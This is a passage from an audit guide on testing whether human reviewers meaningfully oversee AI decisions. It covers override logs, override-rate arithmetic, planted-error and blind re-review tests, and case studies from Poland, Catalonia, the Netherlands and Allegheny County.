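Shahid and colleagues want an auditor to be able to replay a case weeks later, including the assignment, the evidence, the reviewer's edit and reason, and the final outcome. This is a good aim for any override log. Their format is a working draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, so an auditor can borrow ideas from it but shouldn't hold the organisation to it as a standard.

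Logging overrides can also discourage them. In the Polish employment service, counsellors who wanted to change the category an algorithm had given a job seeker had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also warned them that it recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, give the justification requirement as one reason why counsellors rarely changed the category. An auditor can check for this in a test copy of the software by accepting one output, overriding another, and comparing the effort and warnings involved.

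### Testing the log for gaps

Suppose the bank reports that its loan officers overrode the AI in 472 of 11,800 logged cases last quarter, or 4 per cent. To check this, the auditor needs the override log, the AI system's record of its outputs, and the final decisions from the case system. The auditor should extract the last two directly or watch someone do it. If the team that keeps the log supplies all three, the same cases could be missing from each.

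The auditor first traces each logged override to the case system. Each should correspond to a real case in which the final decision differs from the AI's output. In 22 of the 472, the final decision matches the AI's original output. A team leader may have reversed those overrides, or someone may have logged changes that were never made, to raise the override rate.

Next, the auditor works from the other records back to the log to find missing entries. The AI system recorded 12,000 outputs, 200 more than the log contains. In the case system, 530 final decisions differ from the AI's output. Of these, 450 match logged overrides and 80 do not. Of those 80, 50 are among the 200 cases missing from the log, and in the other 30 the log records that the officer agreed with the AI. A computer can match all 12,000 cases, so the auditor does not need to sample.

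If all 80 are overrides, the true override rate is 552 out of 12,000, or 4.6 per cent. That is close to the reported 4 per cent, but the auditor should still find out what the 200 missing cases have in common. If they all come from one branch, for example, the bank has no evidence that anyone reviewed that branch's applicants.

This matching cannot find cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the AI and changed its recommendation by editing the inputs. Suppose an officer thinks a refusal is wrong, raises the applicant's monthly income from £1,900 to £2,300, and runs the system again. The system now recommends approval, the officer accepts, and the log records an agreement. To find such cases, the auditor can list every application that the system scored more than once and compare the inputs. Some changes will be legitimate corrections, supported by a payslip in the file. An unusual number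 of scores just above the approval threshold can also suggest that officers altered inputs to get approvals, if they know where the threshold is. The auditor should also ask about approvals by email, private spreadsheets, and applications that staff deleted and entered again.

In Poland, counsellors could influence the result before the system produced a score. The system used 24 questions, and counsellors answered 16 of them based on an interview, choosing from lists that the job seeker could not see. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work, but homelessness was not among its 22 possible answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the only real problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that, whatever the score, a homeless person ended up in the third category, which offered the least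 help.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such practices as working around the system "without overtly correcting it". When a counsellor chooses the answers, the log can show perfect agreement even though the counsellor largely determined the result. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the recorded answers with notes or documents, or sit in on interviews.

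Finally, the auditor finds out who can edit the log, checking system administrators and the software supplier as well as managers. Nobody whose bonus depends on the override rate should be able to edit it. The auditor can try to alter and delete an entry in a test copy to see whether the system prevents or records each attempt.

CHAP's design has two protections against tampering. Its log is append-only, meaning that users can add entries but not change old ones. Each override also carries a content hash, a short code calculated from the text, which no longer matches if someone later changes a character. An administrator who can replace both the text and the code could still hide a change, so a copy of the codes should be kept where that administrator cannot reach it. Neither protection detects an entry that was false when the reviewer made it.

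### The arithmetic of an override rate

Once the log is reasonably complete, the override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong outputs, which make up *e* of all cases, and they wrongly change a share *f* of the correct outputs, which make up the remaining 1 − *e*. Adding the two gives:

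**override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f***

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of its correct outputs. The override rate is then 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.03 + 0.0095, or 3.95 per cent. Now compare this team with a reviewer who changes 3.95 per cent of cases at random. For 10,000 cases, the results are:

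| Review | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | 500 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 395 | 300 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 295 |
| Random | 395 | about 20 of 500 | about 375 of 9,500 | about 855 |

The random reviewer catches almost none of the errors and leaves customers worse off than if nobody had reviewed anything.

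A steady override rate can also hide a fall in the catch rate. Suppose an update doubles the AI's error rate to 10 per cent, while the override rate stays at 3.95 per cent and the false override rate at 1 per cent. The catch rate must then have fallen from 60 to 30.5 per cent, because 0.10 × 0.305 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0395. If the AI's error rate instead falls to 2 per cent, and the catch rate and false override rate stay at 60 and 1 per cent, the override rate drops to about 2.2 per cent. A manager might wrongly conclude from that drop that staff had stopped paying attention.

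### What a rate can prove

On its own, an override rate shows only how often reviewers departed from the AI. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) suggested in its draft guidance that organisations count how often a reviewer rejects an algorithm's outcome. It described this count as "a starting point for further investigation" (quoted in PPC Land, 2025).

An auditor who also has an estimate of the AI's error rate can use the override rate to work out the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. Each correction requires an override, so that share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. With an override rate of 1 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent, reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right.

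A similar limit applies when the override rate is higher than the error rate. If reviewers change 12 per cent of cases and the AI is wrong in only 5 per cent, they must have changed correct outputs in at least 7 per cent of cases, so more than half of their overrides were mistakes.

These limits depend on the estimated error rate, which is often too low, for instance because the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. The first conclusion still holds if the true rate is higher, since reviewers would then have missed even more errors. The second may not hold, because if the AI is really wrong in 12 per cent of cases, all the overrides could be correct.

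The same reasoning applies to a rate of zero. Reviewers corrected no errors, but there may have been none to correct, especially in a small number of cases. If cases are independent, a team with a long-run override rate of 3.95 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of making no overrides in 50 cases, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of making none in 200.

An override rate of zero is strong evidence against the process if the auditor can show that the AI made errors. Suppose officers reviewed 5,000 recommendations without changing any, and the validation team estimates that the AI gets at least 2 per cent of such cases wrong. Roughly 100 or more wrong outputs passed through review. This disproves any claim that officers correct the AI's mistakes, but they may still have read the files, because automation bias could lead them to accept wrong outputs. To find out whether officers skipped the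 files or deferred to the AI, the auditor has to look at how they work and measure the share of errors they catch, using planted errors or blind re-review.

### Two published rates from before 2025

The two best-documented override figures are historical and come from public services. Neither system used machine learning, but staff faced the same choice between accepting an output and changing it.

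In Poland, counsellors changed the category the tool had assigned in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to 2015 ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had used this option at least once, so almost half could truthfully have told an auditor that they had overridden the system. Even if the tool had put only one job seeker in twenty in the wrong category, counsellors could have corrected at most about 12 per cent of its errors through the official option.

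The low rate did not mean that staff trusted the system. In an official evaluation described in *Poland*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their day-to-day work, and 80 per cent concluded that it should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

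Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, later grouped the influences on Polish counsellors under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An auditor who finds a low override rate should therefore hesitate to blame individual reviewers.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, break the terms of a furlough or become violent. About 100 "validators" check its result against the information that other staff have entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, written around 2021, quotes the justice department official Jordi Camps as saying that the two match "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of at most 5 per cent, but the figure is an official's estimate with no published count to support it.

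Whether 5 per cent is low depends on how often the tool is wrong. Government sources told the Catalan newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's level of success is between 75 and 80 per cent. If this means that 20 to 25 per cent of its results are wrong, validators who change 5 per cent can correct at most a quarter of the errors. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and the sources do not define success. A prediction can also turn out false even though it was reasonable at the time, in which case the validator had no mistake to find.

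Older data suggest that validators have reason to disagree with the tool more often. According to an official 2014 report, the tool had rated 43 of every 100 inmates who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. The department has since updated the tool. But the validators see its result before they give their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tool is right.

An auditor could examine every disagreement. Euronews (2024) reports that, according to an Eticas audit, RisCanvi affected roughly 7,713 people as of 2022, and staff interview inmates every six months. With two assessments per person each year, a 5 per cent disagreement rate would produce about 770 disagreements a year. A small team could read that many files, but it would also need to sample the agreements, since any errors that validators missed would be there.

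### Breaking the rate down

The overall override rate is more useful when the auditor splits it into groups, such as by reviewer and by the AI's confidence level. The groups are preferably chosen in advance, because 40 reviewers and five confidence levels give 200 combinations, and a few will look strange by chance.

Comparing override rates by reviewer works best if everyone draws cases from the same queue. At an average rate of 3.95 per cent, an officer with 300 cases would make about 12 overrides, and the number would usually fall between 5 and 19 by chance alone. The auditor should look more closely at an officer with none or with 35. The officer with 35 may be careless, or may be the only person reading the files, so the auditor should read some of those overrides before judging.

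Overrides can help or harm customers, and an organisation that presents human review as a protection for them should know how many do each. Suppose a bank's AI recommends 8,000 loan approvals and 2,000 refusals, and officers override 395 of these recommendations. If 380 overrides turn approvals into refusals and 15 turn refusals into approvals, officers have changed 4.75 per cent of the approvals but only 0.75 per cent of the refusals. The review may protect the bank from bad loans, but it does very little for applicants whom the AI wrongly refused.

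Poland's training materials told counsellors that they could change a job seeker's category if they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and answers, so an override could go against the job seeker. A stricter decision does not necessarily correct an error. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, an older study of officers who supervise offenders, describes how an officer can move someone the tool rated low risk to a higher level of supervision. Its subtitle gives the result as "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction".

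If the AI reports a reasonably accurate confidence score, good reviewers should override it more often when the score is low. An override rate that is the same at every confidence level looks more like random selection. But if overrides occur only in borderline cases, reviewers may be deferring to confident outputs or making harmless changes to meet a target. The auditor can examine some high-confidence cases in which the file contradicts the AI, because a reviewer with automation bias is likely to miss those.

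The time an officer spends on a case can reveal sham overrides as well as sham agreements. An officer who changes a decision six seconds after opening the file has probably not found a reason in it for the change. If agreements take a median of nine seconds and overrides four minutes, officers may be deciding at a glance which files to read. The auditor still has to compare these times with how long a file takes to read and with the officers' workload.

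Appeals provide some independent evidence of missed errors. Suppose 60 refused applicants appeal, 24 succeed, and the log shows that an officer agreed with the AI's refusal in 22 of those 24. The auditor should first remove any of those 22 that succeeded because of new evidence, which the officer could not have known about. If 15 remain, officers missed at least 15 errors that they could have caught. The true number is probably higher, since many people with a good case never appeal and nobody appeals against a wrongly approved loan.

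Some organisations have few appeals to learn from. Polish job seekers had no procedure for appealing against their category, and AlgorithmWatch reports that a Catalan inmate would find it very difficult to challenge RisCanvi's output, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. Auditors can't judge the quality of the review in such a system from a lack of successful appeals.

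### The Dutch tax authority's missing evidence

The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, had a more basic problem. It could not show that its human intervention was meaningful. It uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The AP asked about these tools in March 2025 and set out the answers that August in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which explains its request for an improvement plan.

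The Belastingdienst said that more than three quarters of the tools involved human intervention. Almost 15 per cent had none, and the Belastingdienst did not know whether a small number did. The AP did not accept the first figure as proof that the intervention was meaningful, and told the Belastingdienst to assess whether it was. The AP also did not treat every tool without human intervention as unlawful, since a decision with no legal or similarly significant effect does not always need it.

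An internal finance ministry memo, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), records the AP's finding that there was too little information to establish whether the Belastingdienst met the requirements of Article 22 of the GDPR. The government's letter to parliament, published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, lists the AP's three concerns. One is that meaningful human intervention does not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst has not yet been able to demonstrate it. An auditor should distinguish between these two possibilities in a finding because they require different remedies. The organisation needs reviewers if nobody reviewed the cases, but better records if reviewers did their work properly and left no trace of it.

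The authority's records of the tools themselves had gaps. The oldest tool dated from about 1994 or 1995, and for more than 15 per cent of the tools, the authority did not know the year it started using them. For more than a quarter, it did not know or did not state how many selection rules they contained. Without a record of the rules in force on a given day, an auditor cannot establish what the reviewer was asked to agree with.

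If staff examine only the returns that a selection tool flags, the override log also lacks human decisions on the rest, however many errors those returns contain. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends using a random sample alongside the algorithm to check whether the tool selects some group too often. An internal auditor could use the same sample to look for cases that the tool should have flagged but didn't.

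On 1 December 2025, the Belastingdienst submitted its plan to bring its selection tools into line with legal and ethical requirements. In February 2026, the AP called the plan a solid basis in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), but said that success depends on how the Belastingdienst carries it out.

In an annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the AP expressed a reservation about the definition of meaningful intervention because the plan relied heavily on whether a reviewer can judge if the tool was right to select a case. The AP also looks for the wider conditions of genuine review, including the power to change the resulting decision. It referred the authority to its final guidance on human intervention, which it had announced in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

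An override log should record the outcome of a check separately from whether the selection was justified. Suppose a tool flags a tax return because of a large deduction for medical costs. An official can agree that the deduction was worth checking and then find that the taxpayer is entitled to it. If the log records only whether the selection was justified, it shows agreement with the tool and omits the decision that matters to the taxpayer.

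The AP expects the Belastingdienst's tests to show, for each tool, whether humans intervene and whether their intervention is meaningful. A central team at the Belastingdienst will sample the tests to see whether departments answer and weigh the questions in the same way. The Belastingdienst aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to correct any defects afterwards. The AP has warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement.

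## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind re-review

An auditor cannot tell from the override log how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch, so they have to measure this with planted errors or blind re-review. Planted errors are easier to score, but they may not resemble the system's real mistakes. Blind re-review uses real cases, but when the two decisions differ, somebody has to judge which was right.

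### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The planted-error test has an older model in airport security, where software called Threat Image Projection adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) presents this as a way to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert, because people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes an obvious mistake.

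This effect can be large. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a laboratory experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. Training does not remove the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners by Wolfe and colleagues, titled "Trained observers miss rare targets, too".

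People who expect few errors seem to want stronger evidence before they report one. Skipping checks can also be a sensible use of time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so the full check saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5 per cent (27 ÷ 600). A loan officer may make a similar calculation about their own time, even though the applicant bears the loss from a missed error.

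Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that, in the 10 per cent condition, a majority vote among several students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because most of them made the same mistake. A team leader who countersigns a refusal may therefore add little if they also expect the AI to be right.

### What regulators suggest

The ICO's audit toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option, but the wording is unclear. It describes exercises in which the organisation provides deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means the organisation misleads reviewers only after they have disagreed, which would test whether they stand by their objections but would leave out reviewers who never object.

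Other ICO guidance suggests a more useful reading. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates the new UK rules, tells organisations to make sure that reviewers remain engaged, critical and able to challenge the system's outputs. An auditor could test this by giving reviewers a misleading output that they ought to disagree with. The auditor can cite the toolkit in support of planted errors, but should present them as an option, not an ICO requirement.

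The EDPS checklist calls for regular "red team" anomaly injections, in which someone deliberately feeds faults into the process, and for a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also requires that the exercise not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

### Running a planted-error test

The auditor starts by choosing types of error that the system has made before, drawing on successful appeals, complaints, incident reports and correct overrides. At the bank, the list might include a contract the system could not read, a debt the applicant had already repaid, and two people with the same name whose records the system had merged. The list should cover wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

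The list should also include cases where something is missing from the file. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and all seven errors that no tool caught were omissions. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but a test with only visible contradictions could still overstate how well they catch errors.

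The auditor can build a realistic case by taking a closed file, changing the identifying details, and keeping the blurred scans and duplicate payslips that real files contain. The wrong output should appear in the usual format, with a plausible reason and confidence score. Two experienced lenders from outside the team then decide each case without seeing that output. If they disagree, or if the answer depends on something outside the file, the auditor drops the case. In an experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) planted 34 wrong scores and discarded 8 after a similar check.

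The auditor also needs test cases with correct outputs, to see whether reviewers leave them alone. Suppose the bank adds 40 planted errors and 80 correct cases over a quarter with 12,000 real cases. The test adds 1 per cent to the queue and, at three and a half minutes per case, takes about seven hours of reviewers' time.

Planted errors should make up a small share of the review queue, because their frequency affects the result. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on them. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20 to 50 per cent, while keeping it at 20 per cent among the other images, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A bank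 that planted too many errors would likewise change the behaviour it was trying to measure.

The test cases should arrive through the normal queue over several weeks, at random times and to randomly chosen reviewers. Whoever assigns the work should not know which cases are tests. A hidden marker in the case system must stop each one before it triggers a letter, a payment or a credit agency search, and keep it out of the override statistics and any data used to retrain the AI. The auditor should first try this block on a dummy case, and name someone who can halt the whole test.

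Before planting the first case, the auditor writes down how to score the answers. The ICO expects a documented test plan to state the criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. At the bank, a reviewer counts as catching an error if they change the output or pass the case to a colleague and identify the right problem. If the reviewer notes the problem but still accepts the output, the auditor should record that separately, because the error would still affect the applicant but the note shows that the reviewer read the file.

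After the last case, the auditor shows the reviewers what they caught and missed, and asks what they saw at the time. Their answers may reveal a simple cause for a missed error, such as a contract that took 40 seconds to open. Airport screeners get feedback immediately because their exercise is also training, but in an audit this would change how reviewers handle the remaining cases.

### What 26 catches out of 40 can show

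Suppose the bank's reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 65 per cent, but another 40 errors of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method for calculating it works with fairly small samples. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

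**[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

For 26 out of 40, this gives a range of about 50 to 78 per cent. If managers have told the board that reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of errors, the result is good evidence against that claim. But the range is too wide to show whether the true rate is above or below 60 per cent.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
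|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| 20 | 13 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| 160 | 104 | 65% | 57% to 72% |

An auditor needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. If ten reviewers share the 40 planted errors in the top row, each sees only four, so the test reveals little about any one person. The calculation assumes that the results are independent. If 15 of the errors involve the same kind of unreadable contract, the interval is too narrow.

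Plans for human review often depend on an assumed correction rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors that an AI system flags. When staff review only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if reviewers correct 60 per cent of these errors, and 21 reach it if they correct all of them. An organisation that makes a similar assumption can test it with planted errors.

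Some audit tests check for a failure that should be very rare, such as a refusal that takes effect without anyone having opened the file. Suppose the auditor draws 59 refusals at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, but there could still be several hundred failures among 12,000 cases.

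A single failure among the 59 rules out that conclusion. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs a sample of 93 and must choose that size beforehand. Adding cases until the result looks acceptable invalidates the stated confidence level.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every output. Signal detection theory, which analyses how people pick out a signal from background noise, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and their general readiness to object (the criterion). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion as where the reviewer draws the line between them.

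*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false override rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. Then:

**sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)**

**criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]**

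A higher *d′* means that the reviewer distinguishes better between wrong and right outputs. A higher *c* means that the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. Consider three loan officers:

| Officer | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 90% | 23% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| C | 65% | 40% | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but B objects more readily. In 1,000 cases with 50 errors, A would correct about 33 errors and spoil 48 correct outputs, while B would correct 45 and spoil almost 220. C is much worse than either at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, yet scoring the reviewers only on planted errors would rank C equal to A, and B above both.

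The distinction helps the auditor look for causes. An officer like C may lack information or knowledge. Officers with good sensitivity and a very high criterion can recognise errors but hesitate to act, so the auditor has reason to ask about pressure from managers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that equal accuracy can hide such differences, because the design of an AI tool may change how much evidence people require.

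How readily a reviewer should override the AI depends on how common errors are and how much harm missed errors and unnecessary changes do. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful. By the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reviewer should override only if the evidence in the file is at least 19 times (95 ÷ 5) as likely to occur with a wrong output as with a correct one. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary change, evidence that points only slightly towards an error is enough. A tendency to accept the AI's advice is therefore not always a fault. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

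If a test has few planted errors, a reviewer may catch all or none of them, and the formula then gives an infinite value. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the number planted, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. The same correction applies to false overrides. It keeps the result finite, but four cases are still too few to judge a reviewer.

### Blind re-review

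For a blind re-review, the auditor prepares copies of real files as they stood when the officer made the decision. The copies leave out the AI's recommendation and score, the officer's decision, and any notes that mention them. An experienced lender then decides each case again. For important decisions, the EDPS recommends a similar arrangement in which two people assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's view.

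Suppose the auditor draws 200 applications at random from those the AI recommended refusing. The officers, who saw the recommendation, refused 190 of them. The blind reviewers refuse 150. The difference of 20 percentage points is an estimate of how strongly the recommendation pulls officers towards refusal.

The blind reviewers may be more lenient than the officers, so the auditor repeats the exercise with 200 applications that the AI recommended approving. The officers refused 6 of these and the blind reviewers refuse 16. Leniency cannot explain both results, since the officers were stricter than the blind reviewers when the AI recommended refusal and more lenient when it recommended approval. Both groups should have about the same time for each file. If officers had three minutes and blind reviewers have an hour, the comparison also measures the effect of time.

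A strong pull towards the AI's recommendation does harm only where the AI is wrong. Among the 200 cases where the AI recommended refusal, there were 44 that the officer refused and the blind reviewer approved. A panel read those 44 files without knowing who had made which decision, and agreed with the blind reviewer in 28. The officers therefore missed at least 28 wrongful refusals. Even if the officers' 10 approvals were all right, they caught at most 10 of 38 errors, or about 26 per cent.

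The auditor needs the panel because competent people disagree even without an AI system. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts who rated videos independently agreed only moderately. To see how much disagreement is normal at the bank, the auditor can have two blind reviewers decide some of the same cases. The officer and the blind reviewer may also miss the same error, so the panel should read a sample of cases on which they agreed as well as those on which they disagreed.

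The auditor can use each test to check the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for software testing that compares how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often the checker misses errors from an independent source. At the bank, officers missed 35 per cent of the planted errors but at least 74 per cent of the wrongful refusals found by blind re-review, a ratio of about 2.1. Either the planted errors were too easy to spot, or officers tend to miss the kinds of mistake the AI tends to make. In either case, the auditor should not report 65 per cent as the catch rate for real errors.

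Auditors can measure the AI's influence more directly by asking officers for a provisional decision before they see its output. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this design in an experiment because, when a person's choice matches the recommendation, nobody can otherwise tell whether the person would have made the same choice alone. If an officer enters "approve", sees "refuse" and changes to "refuse", the log records the AI's influence on that case. But officers may defend an answer more firmly than usual once they have committed to it, so the test could underestimate the AI's influence in normal work. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing staff without the system, which could reveal a loss of skill over several years.

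### The Allegheny score fault

An organisation's past accidental errors can test reviewers in the same way as planted ones. The best-documented example comes from Allegheny County in the United States, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Database queries mistakenly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high.

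De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 per cent when it was not. They had apparently noticed risks that the displayed score understated, and the results of the investigations gave some support to this. Where the displayed score was too low, more than half of the investigated reports led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated reports.

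Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers sent 66 per cent of all marked reports for investigation, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. In lower score bands, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

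These figures are not catch rates, because a report with an inflated score could still have deserved investigation, and the recalculated score was itself only a prediction. Many of the errors were also small. The workers had advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. They heard the details of the call, could look up the correct records, and had done the job before the tool existed. Even so, they were trained staff making real decisions with serious consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial with deliberately wrong scores would have been unethical.

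An auditor can search the AI system's incident records for periods when it gave wrong recommendations. If the bank's system misread one type of payslip for three weeks in March, the auditor can recalculate the affected recommendations and count how many wrong ones the officers changed. This requires no deception, but the result applies only to that type of fault.

### Experiments on catching AI errors

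The experiment by Dong and colleagues comes close to the audit test above. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw an AI system's ratings and said how far they agreed. The researchers warned them that the system could be wrong, but did not mention planted errors. The participants caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. The formulas above give a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means the participants were rather reluctant to object. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were off by two points on the five-point scale and 55 per cent of those off by four.

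Participants seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. That did little harm in the experiment, because their independent rating was the default. In most override processes the default is the AI's output, so a reviewer who doubts a wrong recommendation but doesn't change it lets the error through.

Doctors have done worse in some tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI system and made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the results show how far people can be misled, not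 how often it happens in hospitals.

A later trial tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers gave 44 physicians six fictional cases and let them choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Its advice was error-free for one group and contained serious errors, inserted by the researchers, for the other. About 70 per cent of participants consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, but doctors have less reason to expect an error from a newer model that makes fewer of them.

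Errors that arise in real work are harder to count. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person supervised a team of AI agents through three experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialised agents' errors. Other agents often found an error first, so the person did not necessarily miss the rest. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person often noticed results that made no scientific sense.

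Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A redesigned screen helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If a bank asks officers whether a new review screen helps them, they could easily say yes even if they are catching no more errors.

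AI assistance can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking the legal requirements in court cases with and without an AI assistant that cited its evidence. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than 25 per cent. If officers decide differently with the AI than without it, an auditor should therefore find out which decisions are better before calling the difference automation bias.

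The type of participant probably explains part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A published catch rate therefore can't replace testing the organisation's own staff.

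### Objections to planted errors

Staff may resent a test that deceives them. The bank can tell officers and their representatives beforehand that it will sometimes insert test cases, what it will record and who will see the results, without giving the dates. This removes much of the deception but not all, since an officer may still worry about an applicant who does not exist. If staff relations are already bad, blind re-review or using a past fault may be better, because neither involves false cases.

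Managers can fairly object that invented cases prove nothing about real ones, but the objection is weaker for closed files with known failures. To check whether the planted cases are realistic, the auditor can mix them with real ones and ask a few experienced officers from another branch to pick out the fakes. If the officers do much better than chance, the auditor should rebuild the cases. Even good cases cannot test how reviewers handle a type of error that nobody has discovered yet.

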